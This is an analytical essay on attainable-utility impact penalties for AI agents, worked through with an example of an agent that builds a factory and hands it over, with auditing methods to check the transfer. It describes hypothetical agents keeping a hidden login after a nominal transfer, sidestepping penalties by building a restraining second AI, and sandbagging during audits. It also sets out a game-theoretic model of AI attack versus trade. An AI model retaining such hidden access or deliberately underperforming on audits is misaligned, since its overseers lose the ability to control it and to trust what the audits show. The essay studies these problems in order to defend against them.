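An agent with no money and no way to earn or borrow any gets zero from all three purchases. It could still persuade the company to give it some bicycles, but that wouldn't be a purchase.

### Goods that are already on sale

The example so far assumes that nobody else sells what the factory makes. Suppose instead that other companies already sell equivalent goods at a slightly higher price, which leaves the agent a surplus of 0.05. The five goals then start at 0.45, and the new factory raises them to 0.46.

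PENALTY = 5 × 0.01 = 0.05

SCALE = 5 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.25

PENALTY / SCALE ≈ 0.012

The agent loses about 0.008 from its task reward, less than a sixth of what it lost when the factory was the only supplier. If the existing goods were just as cheap, the ratio would be zero. A factory that makes a scarce product therefore raises the score far more than one that adds to the supply of a common good, even if both are the same size and cost the same to build.

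This assumes that the company leaves its customers some of the benefit. A sole supplier could raise its price until the agent had to give up 0.30 elsewhere, leaving no surplus. In practice it would probably charge all customers the same price, and those who valued the product most would keep a surplus.

### When the factory lowers the price

A large enough factory changes the price of a common good too. Suppose competition from the new factory forces every seller to cut prices, so that the agent gives up 0.15 elsewhere instead of 0.25 to get the same goods. Its surplus rises from 0.05 to 0.15 on each of the five goals, and the ratio is 0.50/4.25, or about 0.12, which is higher than for the scarce product. An auditor should therefore check how much the factory changes what a buyer can get for the same money, and consider the factory's share of total supply as well as whether it has rivals.

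Every other buyer also gains from the price cut, including people who might use the cheaper parts to compete with the agent, but AUP ignores their gains. Even if the company refused to serve the agent, the agent could still benefit by buying from another seller whose price had also fallen. Unlike spillover, this gain requires the agent to act, because it has to spend its money to benefit.

Price changes can also hurt the agent. If it earned its money by selling the same goods, the new factory would reduce its income and lower its attainable utility for most goals. Only the absolute-change penalty would count that loss.

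### What AI agents can do with money now

How much of this applies to a real agent depends on whether it can pay. The payment services that companies introduced in 2026 mostly let an agent spend someone else's money within limits. Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account that AI agents can use under set permissions (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026). A Walmart feature due in November will let customers set a spending limit and require their approval before an agent completes a purchase (Cross, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, 2026). Cross also reports that the payments processor FIS wants agents to have their own virtual cards, with spending limits and a list of permitted merchants.

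Large US banks are stricter. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest let outside agents look at customer accounts but not move money on their own. Cross names them as JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab. Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026).

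PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues against assuming that agents will need their own money. Who owns the money makes no difference to AUP. An agent with a company card could spend up to the limit on any auxiliary goal until somebody stopped it, so the card counts towards its attainable utility. Requiring approval helps more. If a person would approve half of the purchases, the ratio for the scarce product falls from 0.075 to 0.0375.

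Agents can also negotiate. In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents acting for employees offered items for sale, bid on other people's items and closed deals without going back to the employees for approval. But the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI system can't make an enforceable contract on its own account. The other party can refuse to perform without penalty, they say, and the company that owns the AI can take whatever the AI earns.

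Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI systems legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, prohibit them from obtaining personhood and bar them from owning property. It would attribute any assets they generate to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and argues that they are premature.

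Such laws affect an agent's score only if they stop it from spending. Suppose the company pays a fee for the factory. If the fee goes to the agent's developer and the agent can't spend it, the fee adds nothing to the penalty. If the agent could spend it, and doing so would add 0.05 to each of the ten goals, the fee alone would give a ratio of 0.125. This is higher than the ratio from being able to buy the products, because money helps with all ten goals and the factory with only five.

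### An AI system running a shop

In April 2026, the startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. By September, $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a visitor's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop sold board games, paperbacks, soap dispensers and a few snacks. One clerk had seen two customers in the first hour of a shift, and neither had bought anything.

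Luna could make many of a business owner's decisions. It hired staff and dismissed one of them for lateness and for charging snacks to the store's card. But people supplied the legal identity and still controlled large payments. Andon Labs is formally the employer (Fortune, 2026). According to Moneywise, its founders had to sign the three-year lease themselves, and their staff still approve significant purchases.

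Luna's losses are weak evidence about its attainable utility, because an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would stop running the shop and try to spend the remaining $60,000 on that goal. Its score would depend much more on which purchases Andon Labs would approve than on whether it could sell soap dispensers.

Other trials had mixed results. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent that ran office vending machines largely stopped having loss-making weeks after it got newer models, better tools and procedures to follow. The agent could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase. An AI-run Andon Labs café in Stockholm has done worse. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days.

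Small shops are also a poor test of how much an agent could earn. An AI system that can rebuild whole programs as cheaply as the one in Epoch AI's benchmark might earn much more by selling code. If a capable agent has "no way to earn any money", the reason is more likely to be that nobody will let it keep its earnings than that it has nothing to sell.

### The case for letting AI systems own property

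Salib and Goldstein want to change that. They argue that future AI systems at least as capable as people should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Their aim is to protect people. They expect such systems to have goals that differ from ours, and they model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for either side:

| | The other side attacks | The other side leaves it alone |
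|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other side alone | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either. It would burden people and give them little in return, so an AI system would have reason to doubt that they would keep honoring it.

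Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them and both sides gain. In the model, each side gains 3 from each completed exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack, so both prefer to keep trading. Property rights are necessary because an AI system would have no reason to trade if someone could take the proceeds.

The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, which is true only if the discounting is mild. With a discount factor γ of 0.996 per exchange, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − 0.996), or 750, which is less than attacking is worth. Trade is worth more than attacking only if γ is above 0.9994 per exchange. But if the two sides made a hundred exchanges a day and γ were 0.996 per day, trade would be worth about 75,000. The argument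 therefore works best for AI systems that trade constantly and care about the distant future.

The worry for handovers is that these rights would let an AI try to buy any asset on the market, or what it produces. An agent with secure earnings could buy the factory's products, rent its machines or make an offer for the whole company, and do the same with factories it had no part in building. Salib and Goldstein say that contracts allow "incremental resource accumulation, rather than once-and-for-all grabs". They see this as an advantage, because an AI system that can get computing power by trading has less reason to seize it.

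AUP would not penalize an agent for a change in the law that it did nothing to bring about. Suppose the new rights raised the agent's attainable utility for each of the ten goals from 0.40 to 0.60. It would rise just as much after the no-op, so the penalty would be zero. SCALE would rise from 4.0 to 6.0, so a later PENALTY of 0.30 would give a ratio of 0.05 instead of 0.075. The agent would face a large penalty only if its own lobbying got the law passed. Its ratio would then be 2.0/4.0, or 0.5, which is higher than for building the factory and keeping it.

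Supporters of the proposal can reply that a purchase needs a willing seller. A company can refuse to sell its factory to the agent, but it has no chance to refuse an agent that uses a secret login. However, a refusal protects only that company's factory, and the agent could buy from another company. At present, a bank or the agent's developer can block all of the agent's purchases at once by cutting off its funds. If the agent owned the money, it could go to court to stop them.

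## Why the order of building and handing over changes the penalty

In the examples of leftover access, persuasion and purchase, the company owned the factory from the first step. An agent might instead build the factory for itself and hand it over afterwards. The company ends up with the same factory, but AUP makes two comparisons with doing nothing instead of one, first for the building and then for the handover, and the agent can lose far more reward.

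### Why a plan to hand over doesn't count

Suppose one of the five goals the factory helps with is making beds. After the factory is built, the Q-value for that goal is the reward the agent would get if it dropped its task and made as many beds as it could. It wouldn't then give the factory to a company that wants bicycles, so the Q-value is calculated as if the agent keeps the factory.

The agent may plan to sign the deed at the next step, but that plan is part of its task, and the calculation replaces it with the best plan for beds, then does the same for each of the other four goals. An agent that plans to hand over the factory therefore has the same ratio of PENALTY to SCALE when it builds, 0.375, as one that plans to keep it.

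AUP is designed to penalize an agent for gaining control of a factory, even if the agent plans to hand it over, because AUP measures what an agent could do, and an agent that controls a factory could change its mind. But the penalty isn't reduced later if the agent does hand the factory over.

### Four routes to a finished factory

When the time comes to hand over, doing nothing would leave the agent with the factory. It could then attain 0.70 on five goals and 0.40 on the other five, so SCALE has risen from 4.0 to 5.5. A full transfer with no remaining channels brings the five goals back to 0.40. The absolute-change penalty counts that loss:

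Total ratio = 1.5/4.0 + 1.5/5.5 = 0.375 + 0.273 = 0.648

With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.43 from its task reward over the two steps. (If the designer had divided by 4.0 both times, the loss would be 0.50.)

Now suppose the agent signs the deed but keeps 90% of its gain, for instance through a login that the company never cancels. The five goals fall only from 0.70 to 0.67, so PENALTY at the handover is 0.15. These totals add the steps and ignore discounting:

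| Route | Ratio at building | Ratio at handover | Loss of task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and keep | 0.375 | – | 0.25 |
| Build, then transfer fully | 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.43 |
| Build, then transfer but keep 90% of the gain | 0.375 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Build under the owner's control from the start | 0 | – | 0 |

The penalty in the last row is zero only if no channels remain. If the agent kept half of the gain through a channel, for example, the penalty for this route would be 0.13.

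Once the agent has built the factory for itself, it loses the least reward by keeping it, more by transferring it nominally, and the most by really transferring it. Each further tenth of the gain that it gives up lowers its reward by about 0.018. If the task reward for signing the deed is 0.10, the agent does best to sign it and keep the login, because this nominal transfer leaves it 0.08 better off, while a real one would leave it 0.08 worse off.

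The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the company receives the factory. If the agent burned it down instead, its attainable value for the five goals would still fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and it would lose the same 0.18 at that step.

The problem is worse if the site would have stayed available. Building then adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, but a full transfer still adds 0.18 if there is no other site, so nearly all of the penalty comes from giving up control.

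### Counting only increases

An increase-only penalty doesn't count the loss at the handover. The first three routes each receive a penalty of 0.25, and building under the owner's control still receives none. The agent no longer loses reward for making the transfer real by cancelling the login, but it doesn't gain any either. If cancelling takes any effort, the agent has a slight reason to leave the login in place, unless the task itself rewards cancelling it.

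Weighting decreases in attainable utility less than increases doesn't fix the ranking, because a full transfer still gets a larger penalty than a nominal one at any weight above zero. If decreases count a fifth as much as increases, the total penalty is 0.29 for a full transfer and about 0.25 for a nominal one.

If a designer went further and refunded the building penalty when the agent gives up the factory, an agent that burned the factory down would earn the same refund. Turner and colleagues warn against a similar incentive, saying that an agent shouldn't build a car and then immediately take it apart. A refund would have to depend on evidence that the company had received a working factory, which attainable utility alone can't provide.

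Ignoring decreases also removes much of the protection against ordinary damage. Wedging a crate into a corner, as in the Options gridworld, mostly reduces what the agent can do, so an increase-only penalty would give it little reason to avoid doing this. An agent could wreck a machine it relied on, or pollute a river it could have fished in, without any penalty. The gridworld experiments included a variant that counted only losses but none that counted only gains, so they don't show how much more damage an increase-only penalty would allow.

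The increase-only penalty still seems better for a handover, because the absolute-change penalty discourages the transfer the company wants. A designer who uses the increase-only penalty will need another safeguard against damage, such as a separate penalty for losses that exempts transfers the company has approved. Someone would then have to check that an approved transfer is what it appears to be.

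### Commitments made before building

The remaining 0.25 comes from the agent's option to keep the factory. If the agent gives up that option before it builds, building adds nothing to the penalty.

A promise to hand over the factory isn't enough to lower the penalty, because an agent pursuing the bed goal would break it. A contract lowers the penalty to the extent that someone can enforce it. Suppose a contract is in force when the site becomes available, and a court would make the agent hand over the factory four times in five. The agent could expect to keep a fifth of the gain, so building adds 0.05 to the penalty. Honoring the contract adds nearly 0.05 more under the absolute-change penalty, because the agent gives up its one-in-five chance of keeping the factory. The total is about 0.10, compared with 0.43 without a contract.

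A fine for breaking the contract would work only if it were large enough. If paying it reduced what the agent could attain by 0.10 on each goal, an agent pursuing one of the five would pay and still be 0.20 better off.

The agent can also be penalized for making a commitment. Suppose the site opens at the next step, and the agent can first give the company sole control of whatever it builds there. If it does nothing, it can still build for itself, so it can attain about 0.70 on the five goals. The commitment reduces this to 0.40, and the agent loses 0.18 under the absolute-change penalty. Building afterwards adds no further penalty.

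Now suppose the task reward is 0.50 for building the factory and 0.10 for a full handover.

| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit, then build for the company | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Build and keep | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Build, then hand over | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

An agent that builds first won't hand over, because by then the handover earns 0.10 but adds a penalty of 0.18. Building and then keeping the factory both look worthwhile, yet the agent ends up with 0.25 when it could have had 0.42. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each one seems to help.

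If the company offers the site only on these terms, the agent never has a better option to give up. Neither step adds a penalty, as in the fourth route. The company can therefore avoid the 0.18 penalty by fitting its own locks before it lets the agent in.

An ordinary planner gains nothing by limiting its own choices, since it can ignore any option it doesn't want. Researchers call an agent time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss to restrict what it can do later. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* considers whether an AUP agent does this because the penalty resets its baseline at every turn or because Q-values depend on the best policy the agent could follow. It concludes that the second explanation is correct. An option the agent would never use can still raise its Q-values for the auxiliary goals, and so its penalty.

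### Automatic transfer

A company could instead have the machines switch to the company's control on a fixed date. If the agent can't stop this, even an agent pursuing the bed goal can use the factory only until that date. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for building is 0.03 if the transfer comes after 30 steps and 0.19 if it comes after 365.

The agent gets no second penalty when the date arrives, because the transfer happens whether or not the agent acts, so the no-op already includes it.

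If the agent can stop the transfer, its best plan for beds is to build the factory and then block the transfer, so building receives the full penalty of 0.25. Letting the transfer go ahead adds no penalty. Blocking it may also add almost none if the calculation compares only a single step, as with the off-switch in the gridworlds.

The full version of AUP, which measures attainable utility several steps ahead, does much better. If that measurement falls after the transfer date, the company already has the factory by then. Building it therefore incurs no penalty, while blocking the transfer incurs one of 0.25, because the agent keeps a factory it would otherwise have lost.

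This is the only arrangement so far in which the agent first controls the factory, no penalty is refunded, and a real transfer is still penalized less than keeping the factory. It works only if the model predicts far enough ahead to include the transfer. The planning agents in the gridworlds looked nine steps ahead, so they would have missed a transfer due after 30 steps. The agent could also use its temporary control to install a hidden login. If the model correctly predicted the effect of that action, installing a login with a 90% chance of surviving the transfer would carry a penalty of 0.23.

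Another way to make the later handover count is to calculate one penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. The penalty would then be 0 for a plan that ends in a full transfer, 0.23 for one that keeps 90% of the gain, and 0.25 for one that keeps the factory, which is the right order. But the agent could abandon the plan later without a further penalty, and it would again have a reason to rescue the vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt.

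### Turner's own-task version

An agent can also use commitments to cheat. In 2020, Turner described an agent that builds a machine to watch its behavior. Whenever the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the machine limits it to what it could have achieved before. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for its own task without raising the penalty. In the factory example, the machine would lock the agent out whenever it tried to make beds but let it in to do its task.

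Turner's answer was to stop using auxiliary goals. Agents usually gain power so that they can achieve their own goals, so the revised penalty measures how much better the agent becomes at its own task. He made three other changes:

- The comparison leaves out the immediate reward for an action. The agent can earn reward now without a penalty, as long as it doesn't become better able to earn reward later.
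- The denominator is the advantage of acting optimally over doing nothing for one step. An agent that follows its best plan therefore gets a substantial penalty even if one step makes little difference to the total.
- Only increases count. The agent can use up a one-time opportunity or choose a cautious plan without losing reward for it.

The result is:

R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · max(0, E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)]) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

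R is the task reward, and V and Q are the agent's optimal values for the task. s′ is the state after action a, and s″ is the state after the no-op. If the denominator is zero, the agent does nothing. Turner tested this version on the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the model-free agent with random goals had disabled it at any λ up to 1.

The order of building and handing over also changes the penalty in this version. Suppose the only task reward is 1 for delivering a factory. If the agent builds the factory first and delivers it at the next step, building makes that reward available, so the ratio is about 1 and the penalty is 0.67. Delivering the factory adds no further penalty. If the agent builds the factory directly under the company's control, it earns the reward at once and has no more to gain later, so there is no penalty.

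Now suppose the task reward counts bicycles, whoever makes them. The agent can expect 0.40 per step without the factory and 0.70 with it. Building the factory under the company's control, with every channel closed, still raises the expected task reward by 0.30 per step. Building is also the best action available, so the denominator is about as large as the increase. The ratio is about 1, and the agent loses 0.67. It would lose the same amount if it kept the factory and made just as many bicycles itself.

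The revised penalty therefore can't distinguish the company's control from the agent's when the task rewards results that either could produce. The spillover that previously affected one or two auxiliary goals now makes up the entire penalty.

A λ of 0.67 wouldn't stop the agent here, because an extra 0.30 at every later step adds up to about 75. Turner proposed starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is sufficiently larger than the penalty for reasonable ones, for example ten times as large. But lowering λ can't make the agent prefer handing over the factory to keeping it if both plans have the same ratio.

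### Objections to the revision

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the revision lost AUP's best feature by dropping the auxiliary goals. An agent doesn't normally follow the best plan for an auxiliary goal, so its ability to achieve that goal can change as it works, and such changes are a reasonable proxy for power. When the penalty uses only the task reward, it mostly discourages the agent from planning for later reward. Shah thought simpler methods, such as settling for a good enough result, would have the same effect.

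Shah also didn't see how an agent could pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager who must make a lot of paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this makes sense only because the instructions name the forbidden actions, and asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a second factory or make people work longer hours. Turner agreed that these were good questions but still suspected that a workable idea lay behind the example.

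If the manager builds a factory for someone else, total production capacity goes up, but the manager's own capacity doesn't. Most people would probably say the manager had kept to the rule, but the revised formula would penalize the manager if the task reward counted everyone's paperclips.

Victoria Krakovna, whose relative reachability method AUP builds on, objected that the task reward is usually a poor guide to what people want, which is why they need an impact penalty. Random goals at least cover many of the outcomes people might care about. In one of Krakovna's examples, an AI system designs viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at its task, but not from letting a virus escape, unless the pandemic helped it design more viruses.

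Turner replied that the revision was meant for superintelligent systems, which might seek power in ways that random goals would not capture. He agreed that it was unsuitable for environments like SafeLife, where the concern is ordinary side effects. Krakovna also expected the agent to either do nothing or just maximize its task reward, depending on λ, and noted that the revision had been tested only on the off-switch gridworld. Turner agreed that more testing was needed.

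Another commenter objected to the denominator. If the best available action is extremely good for the task, a moderately good action gets only a small penalty, even if it greatly increases the agent's power. Suppose the agent could seize every factory in the region and raise its expected reward by 3.0 per step. Building one bicycle factory would then have a ratio of only 0.1, although the factory is the same. Turner thought limiting the size of rewards would help, as long as reasonable plans could still earn a fair share of the maximum.

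The researcher Stuart Armstrong also found a way around the revision, in which the agent builds a second AI system that pursues the same task and restrains the first. The original agent can then do no better by acting than by doing nothing, so its later penalties disappear while the second system continues the task. Turner largely agreed that agents could undermine AUP by restricting their own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. In a handover, the new owner therefore has to be independent of the agent, because giving the factory to a system that the agent built for its own task would look like a loss of control.

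Turner later came to think that penalizing an agent's average gain across many goals creates more sensible incentives than penalizing its gain on its own task. In the ten-goal example, an average-gain penalty gives the same results as the increase-only penalty for all four routes. The two differ on spillover, because the average-gain penalty lets the gains and losses from the company's bicycles cancel out, so the agent isn't penalized. But an agent could also avoid the penalty for a gain on weapon parts by giving up an equal amount on wheelchair parts.

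## Testing whether a transfer has removed the agent's gain

The handover examples used an assumed figure, such as 90%, for the share of its gain that the agent keeps. An auditor with a simulation of the factory, the company and the agent could measure that share. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a handover, so this procedure comes from the definition of attainable utility, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

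### The procedure

1. Choose the auxiliary goals, the discount factor and the model of the owner, and keep them fixed.
2. Run the simulation without the factory. Give the agent one goal at a time and have it pursue that goal as well as it can. If it could still build a factory after doing nothing, leave it that option.
3. Add the finished factory, in the owner's hands and with every channel open, and repeat the runs.
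4. Repeat them with the agent in full control of the factory.
5. Close the channels, alone and in combination, and repeat steps 2 and 3 each time.

In the ten-goal example, the factory helps with five goals. On those five, the agent attains 0.40 without the factory and 0.70 with full control of it. If the agent attains 0.67 when the owner has the factory, it has kept 0.27 of a possible 0.30 gain, or 90%. Extra runs in which the agent does nothing, with and without the factory, show how much of that retained gain is spillover.

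To withdraw credentials, the auditor makes the simulated machines reject every password and key the agent has, including any it created. To end contact, the auditor blocks the agent's messages to managers, staff and customers, but can leave a fixed-price order form open so that the agent can still buy things without persuading anyone. To remove the budget, the auditor takes the agent's money and stops it from earning or borrowing more.

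The auditor has to apply each closure to the runs without the factory too. Suppose money adds 0.05 to what the agent can attain on every goal, with or without the factory, and the factory adds another 0.05 through some other channel. If the auditor takes the money away only when the factory is present, the agent attains 0.40 in both cases and seems to have gained nothing.

The agent also has to replan after each closure. If it sticks to a plan that relied on the login, it will fail when the login stops working, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that no other channel exists.

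The test measures what the agent has gained by the end of the handover, not the total AUP penalty, which also depends on the order of building and handing over. It also measures what a particular agent can do, whereas AUP's formula assumes optimal play. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* explains the difference with a lottery. Anyone could happen to pick the winning number, but that hardly gives them the power to win. Similarly, some sequence of keystrokes is the factory's password, and an agent playing optimally in a fully known simulation would type it on the first attempt without having seen it.

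The appendix therefore defines a second version of power, based on the best policy the agent knows. Its example has five possible end states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that moves at random averages 0.50, one that can find three of the end states averages 0.75, and one that can find all five averages 0.83. The test measures this second kind of power, so its result can rise as the agent learns, even if the company changes nothing.

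### Closing channels together

Suppose the agent has a login and a maintenance job, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of giving it full use of the factory.

Chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

Gain per goal = 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.297

The agent's gain is 0.297 with both routes open and 0.27 with either one closed, so each closure seems to remove only 0.027. An auditor who closes only one route at a time could conclude that neither matters much, although closing both removes the entire gain. If a single security review would cancel either both routes or neither, closing one might not reduce the gain at all.

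Closing each channel separately and adding the results overstates the agent's gain when it needs both channels. For example, it may need a login to enter a design and a job on site to load the machines. Both work 81% of the time, which gives the agent a gain of 0.243. Closing either channel removes the whole gain, so the two results add up to 0.486, which is more than full control of the factory is worth.

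Weak channels also overlap. If the agent has a 0.20 chance of persuading the owner and a 0.15 chance of buying access at almost no cost, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.32, which is less than their sum of 0.35. The next table adds a login that works with probability 0.9.

| Channels closed | Gain per goal | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 93% |
| Contact | 0.275 | 92% |
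| Budget | 0.276 | 92% |
| Contact and budget | 0.270 | 90% |
| Login | 0.096 | 32% |
| Login and budget | 0.060 | 20% |
| Login and contact | 0.045 | 15% |
| All three | 0 | 0% |

Ending contact and removing the budget seems to achieve almost nothing while the login still works, but once the login stops working, these steps remove all of the agent's remaining gain.

Three channels have eight combinations of open and closed, and ten have 1,024, so an auditor may need a shortcut. One is to close every channel and then reopen each one by itself. Reopening either the login or the maintenance job brings back a gain of 0.27, so each is enough alone. This test would miss two channels that work only together, but the auditor could tell that something was missing, because the agent would gain 0.243 with every channel open and nothing from any single channel. If the agent still gains something with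 every channel closed, and the gain isn't spillover, there is a channel that nobody listed.

### Measuring control in bits

Researchers have already built some parts of such a test. The closest is the method in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Empowerment, the measure from information theory mentioned earlier, counts control in bits. If an agent can make a factory produce either bicycles or beds, and chooses each half the time, its choice carries one bit of information about what the factory makes.

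Attainable utility, unlike empowerment, depends on how much the outcomes are worth for each goal. A choice between two colours of paint for the factory door counts as one bit of empowerment, whether or not the colour matters to any goal. Empowerment is also usually defined over a fixed number of future steps, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives an example in which the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. Song and colleagues avoid this by picking the future step at random, with nearer steps more likely.

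Effective empowerment counts only what the agent actually does. If an agent could log in but never tries, this measure ignores the login, while AUP counts it in full. An auditor using effective empowerment would therefore have to give the agent goals that make the login worth using.

The method, EELMA, uses text records of what an agent saw and did. It learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one, first without the agent's action as an input and then with it. The estimate is the average improvement in the score when the action is included. In a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact answers are available, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those answers.

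In one experiment, Song and colleagues changed a simulated shop's administration website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the minus sign is estimation error. The method identified the login as important even though the website gave no reward for it. An auditor could run the same comparison before and after a company cancels an agent's password.

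An empowerment test would need care, because agents can score highly without controlling anything useful. In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, empowerment rose with model size on airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 for three sizes) but fell with model size on retail tasks. The smaller models in retail invented invalid commands and received varied error messages, which the method counted as influence. An agent that tried hundreds of passwords that no longer worked might score highly for the same reason. Song and colleagues also say that empowerment leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so it would be a poor test of persuasion.

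A good transfer should also leave the owner in control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured something similar for a bystander. They trained an AI assistant to help one simulated person in a small grid, then compared a second person's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. The second person lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and how it had learned to help. The 96% figure came from an assistant that inferred the first person's goal and could freeze the second person in place.

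An auditor could compare the owner's empowerment with and without the agent in the same way, but the result would depend on the baseline. In one layout, the second person started out trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. This counted as a loss, presumably because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It would not have counted as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The auditor could also score the owner's side of the transfer with Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power, which they describe as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

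### An agent that doesn't try

The test assumes that the agent does its best on every goal. If the agent holds back throughout and attains only two thirds of what it could, the measured gain from full control falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The ratio of PENALTY to SCALE stays at 0.375, because both shrink by the same factor. An agent that holds back only when the factory is there is a more serious problem. It could attain 0.40 with and without the factory, and the transfer would then appear to have removed the whole gain.

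Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a check that could help. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, researchers test the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gave noisy readings. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. In tests run in March and April 2025, all the models compared took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built shorter towers than they could have. Telling a model to "really go for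 it" helped only a little.

For the factory, an auditor could test separately whether the agent can log in, operate the machines and write a convincing request. Suppose an agent with those skills would be expected to score 0.67 on a goal, random behavior scores 0.10 and the agent scores 0.43. Its goal-directedness is then 0.33/0.57, or 0.58. If its goal-directedness were much lower with the factory than without it, that would suggest the agent was holding back. But an agent that also failed the separate tests on purpose would pass this check.

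Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test for it from neuropsychology. Someone who can't answer two-choice questions should be right about half the time, and scoring well below that requires knowing the answers and avoiding them. An auditor could show the agent pairs of requests and ask which one the owner would grant. However, when the small language models in the paper were told to underperform, they tended to favor certain answer positions rather than avoid correct answers, so an agent could be sandbagging without scoring below half.

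### Owners who are too easy or too hard to persuade

A language model will probably play the owner, since real managers can't take part in thousands of runs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which volunteered more information and complained less. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models couldn't follow complicated instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

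These customers wanted the agent's help, which is different from deciding whether to let it use a factory. Two studies of persuasion are closer to that decision. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models and people agreed only slightly about which arguments change minds, scoring 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were also harder to persuade when they judged the exchange as observers than when they played the person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that trivial arguments persuaded two kinds of simulated person built on language models, while one that tracked its beliefs as linked probabilities resisted them. The ranking of AI persuaders depended on which simulated person was used.

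An error in how often the simulated owner agrees to requests shows up only in runs with contact open. If the simulated owner agrees to 40% of requests and the real one would agree to 20%, the measured gain with only contact open is 0.12 instead of 0.06. With the login open too, the gain is 0.282 instead of 0.276, so the error is easy to miss. The auditor should therefore close the other channels, try several simulated owners, and check whether any of them gives in to a request with no real argument behind it.

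Favoritism in a simulated user is harder to catch. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four existing sets of checks all missed a simulated user that gave one agent more favorable feedback than others. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulations, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. In a handover test, real managers could answer a sample of the agent's requests.

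### Too few goals or too few runs

A small random sample of goals can easily include none that the factory helps achieve. In that case, even full control in step 4 adds nothing, so a result of zero when the owner has the factory doesn't show that the transfer removed the agent's gain. A result that changes a lot with a fresh sample is another sign that the sample was too small.

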